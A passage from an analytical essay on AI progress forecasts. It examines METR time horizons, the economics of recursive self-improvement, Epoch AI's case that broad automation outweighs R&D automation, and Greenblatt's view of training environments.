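The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The measure was therefore becoming less informative just as models approached the level the forecast depends on.

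Automated coding could also make continual learning arrive earlier than Patel expects. A reader of his December essay suggested that if the research would take another 5 to 15 years at the normal pace, AI systems that did nearly all the coding and helped to analyse experiments might cut that to one to three years. That fivefold speed-up would require AI systems to take over at least 80% of the work, even if they did their share instantly.

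Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. At 20%, ten years of research would still take more than eight years. The increase from 5% is large, but the speed-up would have to be much greater to produce the compression the reader described.

### Whether AI research can feed on itself

Companies already use AI systems to help build better ones, which then help to build their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

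return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which something rises when its input rises by 1%. The economists estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. When algorithmic efficiency triples, training a system to a given level of ability takes a third as much computing power.

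They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, and estimated the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, the remaining quantity must exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives a product of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

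At that strength, each improvement eventually leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. If nothing else changed, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original improvement. The feedback would add a lot to progress but couldn't sustain an acceleration by itself.

Even 9% may be too high. Engineers report how much more productive they feel, but the condition applies to the whole research effort, including experiments that have to wait for computing power. Amodei's estimate of a 20% total speed-up may be closer to what the formula requires. If that speed-up built up over a year in which the index rose by about 15 points, each point added little more than 1%. His estimate is also rough, and it predates the strongest models of 2026.

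Cunningham and colleagues stress the uncertainty and say the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But they also explain why an acceleration might stop. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a thousand times as efficient still leaves the total just over 50. Progress is fast at first, then stalls at a factor of two until AI can improve the other process as well.

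They expect the biggest gains on tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains on tasks whose results take many, such as designing a new kind of neural network. Both kinds of task are AI research, but they may need different training loops.

Their formula includes only the abilities that help improve algorithms, so AI could keep getting better at AI research without a matching acceleration in law, management or laboratory work. The economists think it plausible that progress would speed up in mathematics, programming and other easily checked tasks, with very uneven effects on the economy. They also allow that the gains could eventually spread to other work.

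How much carries over will depend on what the automated researchers discover. A method that made all training ten times cheaper would help developers run more loops, but it wouldn't give them a good grader for novels or shorten the wait for a result that takes two years. A learning algorithm like the one Byrnes describes would help with almost everything.

### Ordinary work and the money it brings in

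Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the idea that AI will automate science first and other work later. Many research jobs require much more than reasoning. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, Epoch AI judged that six could be done with abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others involve handling dangerous materials, using laboratory equipment or directing long studies. By the time AI can do all this, it should be able to do most ordinary jobs too.

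That argument is less convincing for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. By late 2026, AI companies reported that their models were leading a substantial share of the companies' own research, while models still failed to finish more than half of the long office tasks in OSWorld 2.0. However, Epoch AI's prediction was about fully automating research, which nobody has done.

Its economic argument doesn't depend on the order. According to Epoch AI, research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US output per hour since 1988. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Automating ordinary work should therefore be worth more than automating research, even if AI can do both.

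Epoch AI also doubts that automated researchers could accelerate AI progress for long without more computing power for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in US manufacturing. Suppose the same figure applied to AI researchers and experiments, and each initially made up half the cost. Without more experiments, even an unlimited number of researchers could then raise output only by a factor of 2^(0.7/0.3) ≈ 5. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. If experiments weren't a constraint, it thinks a self-sustaining acceleration would be about as likely as not.

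Broad automation could speed up AI research too, because revenue from ordinary work pays for more computing power and training. In the example of 10,000 tasks, 100 loops at a time cover 1,300 tasks a year. If the revenue let developers double the number of loops every year, they would cover 1,300 tasks in the first year, 2,600 in the second and 5,200 in the third, and finish the list just over a month later. Reinvestment would cut the total time from nearly eight years to just over three, even without broader generalisation or automated engineers. It would not speed up the tasks whose feedback takes two years.

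### Better environments and the existing trend

In 2025, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued against expecting a jump in progress once companies build good training environments. He thought better environments had already driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the measured trend included their effect. In his view, AI progress looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart because companies keep making difficult advances, many of which seem to insiders large enough to break the trend. Without new advances, progress would slow.

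Greenblatt acknowledged that companies might only recently have begun to take the quality of environments seriously. But he expected the overall gain to be modest, because the people and money would have to come from other projects that were probably almost as useful. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning, starting in 2012, and, less certainly, large-scale pre-training. He thought a comparable breakthrough in environments was possible but unlikely.

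Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have mostly supported his view. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra. That is about 16 points a year, even though companies were spending heavily on environments.

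METR's time horizons rose faster than Greenblatt had projected. He calculated that by 2028, models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked programming tasks that take a person a month. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. To reach a working month of 167 hours in three years, the horizon would have to double about every six and a half months. At that rate, the best horizon in February 2026 would have been about seven hours, but METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month. Estimates that high are imprecise, and they don't show how much of the increase came from better environments rather than larger models or more computing power.

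So if a forecast already extends the trend, the data give little reason to add a further speedup for better environments. Particular skills can still change suddenly without the average showing it. If a company builds its first good environment for insurance claims, its models may get better at handling claims within months while the overall index stays on trend. When an insurer can usefully automate that work could then depend on training in that one environment, even if the date for the economy as a whole does not.
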